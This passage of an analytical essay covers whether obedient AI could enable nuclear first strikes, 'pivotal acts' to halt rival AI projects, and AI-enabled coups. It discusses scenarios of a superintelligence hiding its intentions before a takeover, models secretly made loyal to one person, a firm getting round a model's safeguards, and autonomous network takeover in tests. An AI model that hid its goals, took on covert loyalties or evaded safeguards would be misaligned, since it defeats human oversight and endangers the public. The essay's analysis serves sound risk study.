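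| Missiles in flight | Tell warheads from decoys, predict their paths, design cheaper interceptors | Fire large salvos, use manoeuvring missiles, send bombs by underwater drone or smuggle them in |
| Command networks | Hack into them to delay or block launch orders | Use several separate networks, bury bunkers 700 metres deep, give submarine crews sealed orders |

Many of these countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced AI. The attacker's tasks are much harder. Modern submarines, for instance, are hard to find because seawater is almost opaque to radar and the vessels are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another.

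The attacker also has to destroy all of the defender's nuclear forces at once. Suppose the defender has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If these chances are independent, it has only a 33% chance of destroying all 110. For a 95% chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.95% chance against each. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missile defences that stopped 95% of them would still let ten through.

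Assuming that each target survives or is destroyed independently may make the attacker's task look somewhat harder than it is. A new way of finding submarines, for example, would probably find most of them or, if the defender had learned to fool it, hardly any. In the extreme case where all 110 targets survive or are destroyed together, the attacker succeeds 99% of the time. But the attacker then has to be sure that the method works, and can't test it without starting the war. An AI could run simulations, but these would depend on guesses about an enemy that was trying to hide. An obedient AI would presumably give its controller an honest estimate of the odds, but it could still be wrong. Lalwani imagines someone telling a president that an AI knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and asks whether the president would believe it enough to act.

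Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs complete success. The dominant academic view is that destroying 90% of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the attacker. The US government has long thought it worthwhile to limit the damage, since losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Using the values at the start of this section, if defences made a failed strike worth −200 instead of −1,000, the chance of success needed for a strike to beat peace would fall from 96% to 87%. For the controller who rates waiting at 0, it would fall from 91% to 67%.

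Some rulers might also care less about their own losses. In the discussion under the online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author argues that an authoritarian government would be willing to attack with a smaller advantage, and that any government might take bigger risks with its civilians once machines had taken over their work.

Fearon's case is stronger against attacks that have to find and destroy physical things than against abilities that nobody can foresee. Fearon admits to having no good answer if an AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons, but regards mind control on the necessary scale as fanciful. Fearon adds that useful discussion of policy becomes impossible if people may credit AGI with any power that the laws of physics allow. Limiting speculation in this way seems sensible for debate, but it is little guide to what a superintelligence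 could do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. On persuasion, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* tentatively predicts that leaders would be easy to manipulate without trusted AI advisers of their own, but hard to manipulate with them.

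### The case that AI could disarm a nuclear power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bold version of the opposing case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the military advantage from superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). In his account, better sensors and targeting would improve missile defence, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI could expose submarines and mobile launchers, leaving one state with a "strategic monopoly". They compare such a state to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison is imperfect because the Spanish were also helped by smallpox and many thousands of local allies.

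*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes in more detail how a state might carry out a successful first strike by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites would look for the wakes of moving submarines, satellites with lasers would search the top 200 metres of the ocean in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow any submarines the satellites found. The same radar satellites would track mobile launchers. Tens of thousands of interceptors, already in orbit, would shoot down the missiles that survived the strike. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce the death toll from millions to tens of thousands and so make leaders less reluctant to attack.

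Pimpale thinks cost, more than physics, has been the main obstacle to all this. If a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. But if AI did most of the engineering and administrative work, the leading country's costs could fall by a factor of ten while its rival's stayed the same. The rival could build more silos and submarines, but each would cost more to build than the leader would spend to neutralise it.

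A tenfold saving may not be enough, because it would only bring the interceptor's cost down to $1 million, the same as the missile's. Pimpale's example of a $100,000 interceptor would require a hundredfold saving. Automating office work alone is unlikely to cut costs even tenfold. Pimpale cites the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development takes 28–48% of spending and administration 21–22%. If AI made both free, costs would still be 31–51% of their old level. To reach a tenth, AI would have to remove most of the cost of production too. Pimpale thinks it could remove some of it, because the price of specialised parts consists largely of design and testing. A device that measures a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000, although its components may be worth only a few thousand.

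Another drawback of orbital interceptors is that most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile takes off. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18. Even at $100,000 each, they would cost more than $160 million. If the ratio held, 40,000 interceptors could destroy about 25 missiles launched together from the same area. That would be useless against a full Russian attack, but it might be enough if a first strike had already destroyed nearly all the rest of the arsenal, which is the use Pimpale has in mind.

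### How far ahead the attacker would have to be

Pimpale's scenario requires a large lead, because a rival with equally good AI could cut its own costs by as much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any one advance would provide such a lead. They picture AI development as a series of small steps. An AI at step 30 might let its owner dominate a rival at step 15, but not one at step 29.

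Rivals can also stay close by training their own models on the leader's outputs or by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the top level would withstand a determined theft attempt by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and moving up to 4 or 5 would take more than a few months. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also expects that the United States will be unable to keep China from following technical progress inside American AI projects.

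In late 2026 the best downloadable models were Chinese, and they were some months behind the strongest public models from American companies. The real gap between the two countries was harder to judge because the leading companies had better models they had not released.

A lead of a few months could become much more valuable if AI took over AI research. In November 2026, the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed it down. If such AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. Theft would narrow this lead but not close it. Suppose the follower steals the leader's latest model every three months and takes a month to put it to use. The follower's AI would never be more than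 four months out of date, but four months would still equal more than three years of progress at the old pace.

The leader would have to use its better AI to build weapons before the lead disappeared, and building them could take far longer than inventing them. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that the US government's own optimistic estimate for building its planned Golden Dome missile shield is three years. The United States expects to launch the first of its new radar satellites only in 2028. AI might shorten such schedules, but rivals would see the satellites going up and could start building decoys. Unless rivals were paying no attention, a lead of a few months would be far too short for most of what Pimpale describes.

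Software is the exception. Winter-Levy warns that a country could suddenly become much better at analysing the satellite images and signals it already collects, without outsiders noticing. The danger depends on whether AI progress gives one country an advantage faster than the others can adapt. In the Cold War, the US Navy was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. This advantage was never great enough for a disarming strike. A very fast improvement in AI could create a similar advantage before the other side knew it needed to respond.

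*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI and would keep finding new ways to protect its weapons. Russia has a much larger arsenal but little ability to compete in AI, and might eventually become too poor to matter, as the Soviet Union did. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm because they have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them. This seems plausible, and it suggests that the likely victims of a first strike are countries that were never going to win the AI race, rather than the ones most discussions of the race focus on.

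### What hacking tests show

Hacking meets the conditions for a tempting first strike better than any other form of attack. Attackers need no factory, can prepare in secret, and rely more on skill than on supplies. Hacking also provides the most direct evidence about AI's role in attacks.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The institute had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in, and both models did original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. At that price, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 attempts.

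The speed of improvement may matter more than the result. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded on this network. In April 2026, a model had only just beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. For this kind of attack, a few months' lead can be the difference between a model that always fails and one that always succeeds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum may be right that a single step rarely brings world domination, but a few steps together can give a large advantage.

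However, nobody was defending the test network. The institute had also turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real defender could notice an intruder, disconnect machines and use equally capable AI to look for the same vulnerabilities. Even a 100% win rate on an undefended network is therefore weak evidence that an attack would succeed on a defended one.

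Nuclear command systems also differ from a company network because their owners keep the most important parts off the internet and run several networks with different software. An attacker would need to get in early and stay hidden, perhaps for months, and being discovered could set off a crisis. Winter-Levy adds that the attacker could not test its malware on the real target and would have to rely on a model built from incomplete knowledge. Fearon notes that a cyberattack would disable a command system only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. A cyberattack could give the attacker minutes or hours to carry out the rest of a first strike, but could hardly replace it.

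Ordinary software is in a worse position, because people repair flaws much more slowly than AI finds them. In November 2026, *Infosecurity Magazine* reported that the security firm VulnCheck had reviewed Anthropic's public list of AI-discovered flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 that were marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. A controller preparing an attack would not report the flaws it found, so its victims would not know what to repair.

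Most known flaws never cause any harm. According to *Clubic*, a French technology site, more than 100,000 entered the public record in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and attackers exploited about 1.4% of them. That share had barely changed, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, to about 1,400. The slow repairs are also better evidence of how overworked maintainers are than of what a government could do for its most important systems. This suggests that AI-assisted hacking is a greater threat to a rival's companies, power grid and data centres than to its nuclear forces, so an attacker could do serious economic damage and still face retaliation.

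AI-assisted hacking could also affect whether states want to strike. Fearon thinks it might be a mild force for peace if both sides are good at it, because no government could be sure its own complicated attack would work. Rendall and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already got into its systems. They also warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis, much as in Schelling's model. A government that suspects malware in its command network might allow more officers to launch its missiles, so that an attack on the leadership could not prevent retaliation. Its weapons would then be safer from a first strike, but more people could start a war by mistake.

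## Using the first obedient AI to stop all other projects

A controller who could not safely disarm a rival might still hope to disable its AI projects. If nobody else could finish an AGI, the controller would have much less to fear from waiting. Alignment researchers have argued about such "pivotal acts" for years, mostly imagining a company carrying them out.

### What counts as a pivotal act

The term "pivotal act" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The entry *Pivotal act* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Preventing all hostile superintelligences would qualify. So would using AI to copy fifty researchers' minds into computers that run them 10,000 times faster, because they could then do 27 years of alignment research in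 a day. Curing cancer would not qualify, because AI projects would continue to compete. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51% would not qualify either. Yudkowsky defined the term this strictly to stop people from calling a modest project pivotal just because it might help indirectly.

Most people now use the term more narrowly, for stopping all other AGI projects. A reader of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* pointed out that even this covers two aims. One is to keep anyone else's AGI from taking control for the foreseeable future, and the other is to control the world forever. Temporary prevention may be much easier, and it might leave humanity free to settle its moral questions later. Arbital calls it the nice case when prevention is only temporary and the collateral damage is acceptable.

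Other governments would find it hard to tell whether a company wanted only to stop other AI projects or to take power. Paul Christiano made this point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). A company with enough military power to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, so states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. It might promise to restrict computers for ten years and then step back, but nobody could make it keep that promise. This is the same commitment problem that makes a declining state attack.

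A group of controllers could also act together. Herd has some hope for a collective pivotal act if there are only a few AGIs and their controllers have similar values. A coalition of the leading countries would have fewer opponents than a single company, and its members could watch one another. But the members would have to agree on when to act, and any of them could warn the targets.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks prevention is necessary

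Yudkowsky made the case for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He argued that a hostile superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was sure to win. In his example, it orders proteins over the internet, uses them to build microscopic machines that spread through the air, and kills everyone within the same second. The method is speculative, but the argument requires only that humans couldn't defeat such a system once it was running. If they couldn't, they would have to prevent anyone from building it.

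The leading project could not prevent this just by holding back. Chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so Yudkowsky guesses that two years after one project becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the leader builds only weak, harmless AI, that won't stop a competitor from causing the disaster. The leader therefore has to use a powerful AI against the other projects while there are still few of them. The usual illustration is an AI that releases tiny machines to find and burn every GPU, the kind of chip that trains and runs most AI models. Yudkowsky does not recommend this, but thinks that a real pivotal act would need an AI nearly as powerful.

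Yudkowsky concludes that there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning ways for an AI too weak to be dangerous to stop all the other projects. He argues that if such an AI could stop them, people could probably do so today without its help. He also argues that humans could not check the AI's plan before it acted, because if they fully understood the plan, they could have made it themselves. Christiano rejects this last step, arguing that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field of research.

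Yudkowsky was mainly worried about AI that nobody controls. If the leading project has instead solved alignment, the main technical objection to a pivotal act no longer applies, because a powerful AI that follows orders is not in itself a danger to the person giving them. But part of the reason for the act also disappears. If the leader published its method and other projects could use it with little extra effort or expense, their AIs would not turn on everyone by accident. A rival could still order an attack, and a careless project could skip the safety work to save time. These dangers are serious, but they come from people, and governments have much more experience deterring and bargaining with people than with uncontrolled AI.

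Christiano thinks the search for a single decisive act is misguided. Aligned AI could gradually make the world safer by speeding up alignment research and convincingly demonstrating the danger. It could also use up "free energy", Christiano's term for the opportunities a hostile AI would need to grow explosively. For example, if aligned AIs had already fixed most software flaws and were doing most of the profitable work, a hostile AI would find it harder to steal computers or earn money. This seems a better answer to a runaway AI than to a hostile government, which already has money and computers.

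### The harm done by planning one

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one project or another probably will cause it if the world lets them all continue. But he denies that the first company with a safe AGI should shut down the others by force. Force here includes hacking competitors to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their chips, running mass media campaigns to have them closed, and threatening to do any of these things.

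Most of the harm Critch describes would come long before the act. A company planning such an act would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world, and other institutions would not want to work with it. As the company grew, its staff would begin to suspect that colleagues with more ordinary opinions were disloyal. The chief executive would have reason to worry, because an employee willing to break into other companies for the greater good might also leave with the AI on a thumb drive. If the company did build something powerful, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves, and might do something rash.

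Competitors would probably hear of the plan, if only because employees change jobs. They would fear for their property, and perhaps for their lives, since an attack on a data centre could easily kill the people in it. In Schelling's terms, they would think the leader more likely to strike, which would make striking first more attractive to them. A government that heard of the plan could arrest the team and take the AI.

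A simple game suggests that the plan might also speed up the race to AGI. *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* models two equally capable projects, each deciding whether to race. A catastrophe is worth −1 to both, and the status quo is worth 0. Suppose, for example, that a finished AI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it doesn't, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. The effect of a pivotal act depends on whether the winner can stop the other project at once.

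| | Winner can stop the other project | Winner cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Racing while the other waits | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Racing while the other races | −0.1 | −0.46 |
| Waiting while the other races | −0.4 | −0.4 |

If the winner can stop the other project, only one AI is ever finished. Each project then does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If the winner can't stop the other project, a race produces two AIs, each with an independent 40% chance of disaster, so the chance of at least one disaster is 64%. A project whose rival is already racing then does slightly better by staying out. A credible pivotal act removes this reason for restraint, but if both projects were going to race anyway, it would cut the chance of catastrophe from 64% to 40%. That benefit shrinks if the race makes both projects more careless.

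Some readers doubted that intentions matter this much. They thought companies would race anyway because the prize is so large, so one company's secret plan might add little to the pressure. Critch had also listed the drawbacks of acting alone without showing that acting together was more likely to succeed. If joint action has only a tiny chance of working, a plan that frightens everyone could still be the better choice.

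A commenter on a later post by Critch argued that an aligned AGI would talk its owners into a pivotal act if that was the best option, and out of it if it wasn't. On this view, what the owners originally intended hardly matters. That may be true of the final decision, but it makes rivals' fears harder to relieve, because even if a company sincerely renounced pivotal acts, they would still expect its AI to change the company's mind.

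### Pivotal processes

Critch thinks the usual argument for a pivotal act wrongly assumes that the company has to do everything itself. Long before it has AGI, a company will probably have other systems it could show to influential outsiders who had not believed such things were possible, and those outsiders could help regulate the technology. Critch does think humanity should have ways to destroy computer hardware by force in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but that AGI companies should not be the ones planning to build them.

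Critch's later post calls this alternative a pivotal process. Its example is an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse devices shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed this on the world, it would be a pivotal act. In a pivotal process, some states and companies might design the devices while others installed them on their own territory. Because the world would change piece by piece, no single step would cause as much alarm as a pivotal act.

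Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, what they would do to countries that refused, and whether they would kill political leaders who stood in the way. He had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening any sufficient plan would be, and he thought Critch's version seemed gentler only because it was vague.

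Yudkowsky is right that sharing the work doesn't remove the need for coercion, but sharing it could change how people react to the coercion. A factory owner who would fight a competitor's break-in will usually let a government inspector look at the same machines. An international body that closed data centres under an agreed law would face less resistance than a company that closed them by surprise, although a powerful country that had never accepted the law might see little difference between the two.

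It is much less clear whether governments could agree in time. Critics of Critch pointed to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. People easily understand why a plague is frightening, and governments would give up far less by banning this research than by restricting AI, yet they had not banned it. One critic conceded a year later that the world had moved slightly closer to stopping AI research than the comparison suggested.

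Participants also disagreed about how to discuss pivotal acts. One thought it unwise to stigmatise them, because there might be a 10% chance that humanity will need one, and people who had never discussed the idea openly would then have to improvise. In the discussion under *Pivotal acts means something specific*, another commenter wanted to drop the term, arguing that it draws an artificial line between decisive acts and all others and encourages people to look for heroic deeds, which rarely make complex systems safer. Estimates of what would work also differed. In the discussion of Critch's later post, one participant gave planned pivotal acts about a 2–5% chance of being the solution. Another, who put most of humanity's hope in a pivotal act, gave pivotal processes about a 2–5% chance of being how the future is saved, if it is saved. Neither figure came from a calculation, and I would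 treat both as matters of taste.

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has since turned to collective action. It supports an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence (MIRI, 2026), and its governance team published an example of one in November 2025. Such an agreement would still have to be backed by force, but it would not require an AGI, and governments could sign it before anyone had one.

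### If the first attack wins

Critch and Yudkowsky debated whether the first group with AGI should stop the others. In Herd's original argument, the first group probably doesn't stop them, and a later attacker wins. A reader of Herd's post objected that to win permanently, the attacker would have to keep anyone from building a new AGI, which would itself be a pivotal act.

Herd replied that such an act could be feasible but so bloody that controllers would put it off, perhaps until only the worst of them would do it. This argument holds if the death toll rises as AGI spreads and controllers differ in how many deaths they will accept. Suppose that stopping all other projects would kill one million people this year and 100 million in three years. A controller who would accept at most 100,000 deaths would never act, and one who would accept ten million would have to act before the toll passed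 that number. In three years, only a controller willing to kill 100 million people would still act.

A well-meaning controller who expects everyone to die without an attack could order one that a selfish controller would avoid. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that completed a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because Yudkowsky expects everyone to die otherwise.

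Controllers also differ in what they would count as winning. Most would want to leave other countries with their people, industry and ordinary computers, and would then have to watch them for years. An attacker without such scruples could destroy everything that might help anyone build another AGI. Herd's post even includes the possibility of starting a new civilisation afterwards. Such an attack could therefore succeed when no acceptable pivotal act exists. This answers the reader's objection only for attackers willing to go that far, who are presumably rare even among the ruthless.

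It is also unclear whether waiting makes it harder to stop the other projects. If an attacker has an independent 95% chance of disabling each rival project, it has a 90% chance of stopping two projects but only a 19% chance of stopping 32. If its AI has meanwhile improved enough to raise the chance per project to 99.9%, the chance of stopping all 32 is 97%, though the rivals' defences would be improving too. Another reader of Herd's post expected several projects to have similar AI at any given time in a slow takeoff. If so, one project might never be able to stop all the rest. Herd's argument is therefore most convincing if a large gap opens late, for example because one controller hides its AI and lets it improve itself while the others hold theirs back.

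### After the act

Burning every GPU would not be a pivotal act by itself, because factories could make more. If the controller destroyed the factories too, other countries could rebuild them, and would probably be more determined to build AGI than before. A software attack might delay other projects even less, since victims with good backups could restore their models. The controller would have to keep looking for new projects and stopping them.

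The controller would also have made enemies of most governments, including some with nuclear weapons. A company would be vulnerable even at home, where police could arrest its staff and the government could seize its AI and give it different orders. Yudkowsky has admitted not knowing how to solve this problem, and doubts that the present owners of the big AI companies, or their governments, would knowingly go along with a pivotal act. Yudkowsky has mentioned the idea of an emergency pact between the head of Google DeepMind and Singapore. But a small state that had helped to destroy so much foreign property would come under intense pressure to hand over the AI.

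To survive, the controller would need to be able to defend itself against armies and make other countries obey its rules. It would then be close to a world government, even if it hadn't intended to become one. It might plan to give up its power after a few years, then find that doing so would expose it to prosecution or revenge. So I doubt that prevention by a single controller would stay temporary.

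Plans for a voluntary halt give some idea of how much work enforcement would take. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict some research. Scher acknowledges that harmless AI work would be hard to distinguish from dangerous work. A controller who imposed a halt by force would have the same difficulty and fewer people to help.

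MIRI's example agreement limits the scale of training and also restricts certain research, because better algorithms need fewer chips. Suppose that training an AGI takes 100,000 chips on the day of the act, and that this number halves every year. Ten years later, training would take about 100 chips, which would fit in a small room. If restrictions on research slowed the halving to once every five years, it would still take 25,000 chips, and inspectors would have a much better chance of finding them. An enforcer that watched only the largest data centres might therefore gain a few years, far less than a long reflection might need.

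Even a perfectly effective ban on all other projects might not buy much time, because the winners could feel pressure to use their own AI quickly. Members of a coalition might fear that a partner would betray them, and leaders might want to settle things before they lost office. In one thought experiment from LessWrong, an AI permanently ends all rival projects, perhaps with the approval of the UN Security Council, and a worldwide electorate then has to choose the goals of a more powerful successor in a hurry. One of the options has a flaw that anyone would recognize once it was explained. If nobody finds it in time and that option wins, people live long and happy lives, but humanity dies out over a few dozen generations. The story is contrived and gives little reason for the hurry. Still, people who had just stopped every other project might well be too frightened of losing control to deliberate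 slowly.

Any halt also needs a way to end. Critics of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* objected that it had no exit plan, and that a thirty-year pause followed by very fast progress could be worse than a smoother path. A defender answered that anyone able to control the pace of progress could still choose a slow path later, and that the agreement would create an international body that could change the rules. A lone controller would also have to decide when others could safely build AGI again, and would have an obvious interest in prolonging the halt.

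## Companies, governments and what obedience changes

Yudkowsky and Critch mostly had companies in mind, whereas Schelling, Fearon and Powell wrote about states. A state that fears a rival has no higher authority to turn to, but a company can usually call the police.

### What a company gains by disabling a competitor

If an AI company broke into a competitor's data centres and erased its best models, some customers would switch, and the attacker would have a few weeks or months without serious competition, depending on how good the victim's backups were. But the attack would be a serious crime in most countries, and the executives who ordered it could go to prison. If a successful attack is worth $50 billion to the company and detection would cost it $1 trillion, the attack pays only if the chance of detection is below about 5%. Lasting control of AGI would be worth far more, but to keep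 it the company would have to defy its own government as well as beat its competitor.

A company that fears an attack also has better options than striking first. It can improve its security, sue, or ask the government for protection. In the simple game of mutual fear, a controller who waits while the rival strikes gets a payoff of 0. If courts compensated the victim well enough to raise that payoff to 1, waiting would be the better choice unless the rival was certain to strike.

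The law protects companies much less across borders. If an American company sabotaged a Chinese one, Chinese courts could not easily jail the people responsible. The Chinese government might retaliate against the United States, and the American government would have to choose between punishing the company and backing it. If it backed the company, the dispute would be between two states again.

For now, competition mainly pushes companies to cut corners on safety. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, writes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. Outside experts typically get a few days to a few weeks to test a new model, whereas companies sometimes used to hold models back for many months. Cutting corners this way is much closer to the early deployment in Tan's model than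 to a military attack.

### The June 2026 order

The US government showed how much power it has over an AI company on 12 June 2026. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

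The department probably relied on export control law, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The department can require a licence by letter, without the public consultation that new rules normally need, and had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. But it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible for a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. The basis is weaker for people who use a model online, because they never receive the weights. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests many members doubted that existing law was enough.

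The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. A company that worked with both, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards. A former White House official said that this could give users a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method revealed only a few minor software flaws, that the government already knew about them, and that other public models could find them too. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the order also cut off people defending computer networks in partner countries. The government eased the order on 26 June and lifted it less than three weeks after issuing it.

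Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported growing concern among other developers and their customers about the government's willingness to intervene. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited for approval before launching it more widely in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now licenses the most powerful models in practice, although an executive order of 2 June had ruled out compulsory licensing. The government kept its framework for this supposedly voluntary system secret. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still could not tell in October which models the framework covered.

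A single letter on contested legal grounds was therefore enough to make a leading AI company withdraw its best products within hours. A company that can be stopped so easily is far from able to impose its will on the world. However, the order, as Anthropic described it, did not prevent American employees from running the models inside the company, and a company can use its AI against competitors without having any customers. To prevent that, a government would have to know what the company was doing with its unreleased models, and it would learn very little about this by controlling releases.

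The government also had reasons to settle quickly. Rozenshtein thinks a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. The more a government depends on a company's AI, for its economy or its army, the more it loses by shutting that company down.

Companies can also use this kind of state power to harm competitors legally. Persuading officials that a competitor's model is dangerous is cheaper and safer than hacking it. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a company the president's family had invested in.

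### What a company would need to act alone

Like a company attempting a pivotal act, one that attacked its competitors without its government's consent would be vulnerable to that government. It would have to keep its best AI secret until the attack, finish the attack before officials understood what was happening, and then either defend its buildings against an army or move its AI out of reach.

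Secrecy is the easiest of these, since companies already keep some models to themselves. Moving quickly may become possible if AI can take over computer networks within hours. Defence is much harder, because a government can cut the power or send soldiers, and a company would need its own weapons or robots to stop either.

A company could act more easily with help from part of the government. A president might want the company's AI to use against political opponents, and the chief executive might want protection from the courts. Neither could seize power alone, but together they might not need many other people.

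If governments control the companies on their territory, a private first strike becomes unlikely. But the decision to attack then rests with a few officials, and nobody has the authority over them that they have over the companies. Early government control of AGI, which Herd favours, would reduce the number of controllers, but the remaining ones would have armies and nuclear weapons.

### Attacks without anyone's consent

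Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can delay, and engineers can leak plans. In August 1991, a group of Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament. The officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Obedient AI could make this kind of refusal much less important. Suppose an attack needs the cooperation of fifty people, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that all fifty cooperate is less than 8%. If AI does the work of 45 of them, the chance that the other five all cooperate is 77%. Real refusals are not independent, because soldiers who see others refuse are more likely to refuse too. But that also favours the ruler with AI, since a system that simply follows orders won't start refusing when others do.

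*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone inside an AI company could secretly make its models loyal to a particular person, and those models might later run weapons or government offices. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and designing weapons. Secret loyalties are especially troubling for relations between states because a government may not know whom it has to deter from attacking.

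Laws could limit who may give orders to a powerful AI, and for what purposes. But a perfectly obedient AI would not resist a leader who ignored these laws. It would be like a police force that puts the leader's wishes above the constitution. Other people would have to stop the leader, possibly while the AI worked against them.

This danger also lasts longer than the danger of AI escaping human control. Once researchers know how to align AI, the risk of accidentally building one that turns on everybody should fall. But obedient AI remains dangerous for as long as anyone can give it orders, because even a good leader eventually has a successor. If leaders change every four years and each has an independent 5% chance of badly abusing the power, the chance that at least one of the first fourteen will do so is just over 50%. Those fourteen terms would last 56 years, and a long reflection may take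 longer than that.

Several controllers might deter one another, but nuclear deterrence depends on a fairly clear line between using a nuclear weapon and not using one. An AI could interfere with a rival's elections, power stations and weapons programmes for years without its owner admitting anything. The rival would find it hard to threaten retaliation because it might not be sure that an attack had happened.

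Replacing people with AI makes preparations for a first strike harder to detect. Critch expected a company that planned a pivotal act to become suspicious of its own staff, but a company with few staff would have few people to suspect. Spies and journalists would also have fewer sources. A peaceful controller could no longer reassure others by pointing to thousands of employees who would surely have noticed preparations for an attack.

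Obedience does remove one cause of war. Part of the risk in Schelling's model comes from attacks that no leader ordered, and an AI that acts only on orders would not start one. Whether this is worth losing humans who might refuse orders depends on whether rogue subordinates or reckless leaders are more likely to start wars. The worst wars of the twentieth century suggest that leaders are.

One remedy is to build AI that refuses to help any individual seize power or start an illegal war. Such AI would not be fully obedient, and its builders would have to decide what counts as legitimate. Governments may not accept these limits. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The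 Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. Anthropic's limits were in a contract, where everyone could see who had written them. A government that built its own AI could leave them out.

### The hope for better advice

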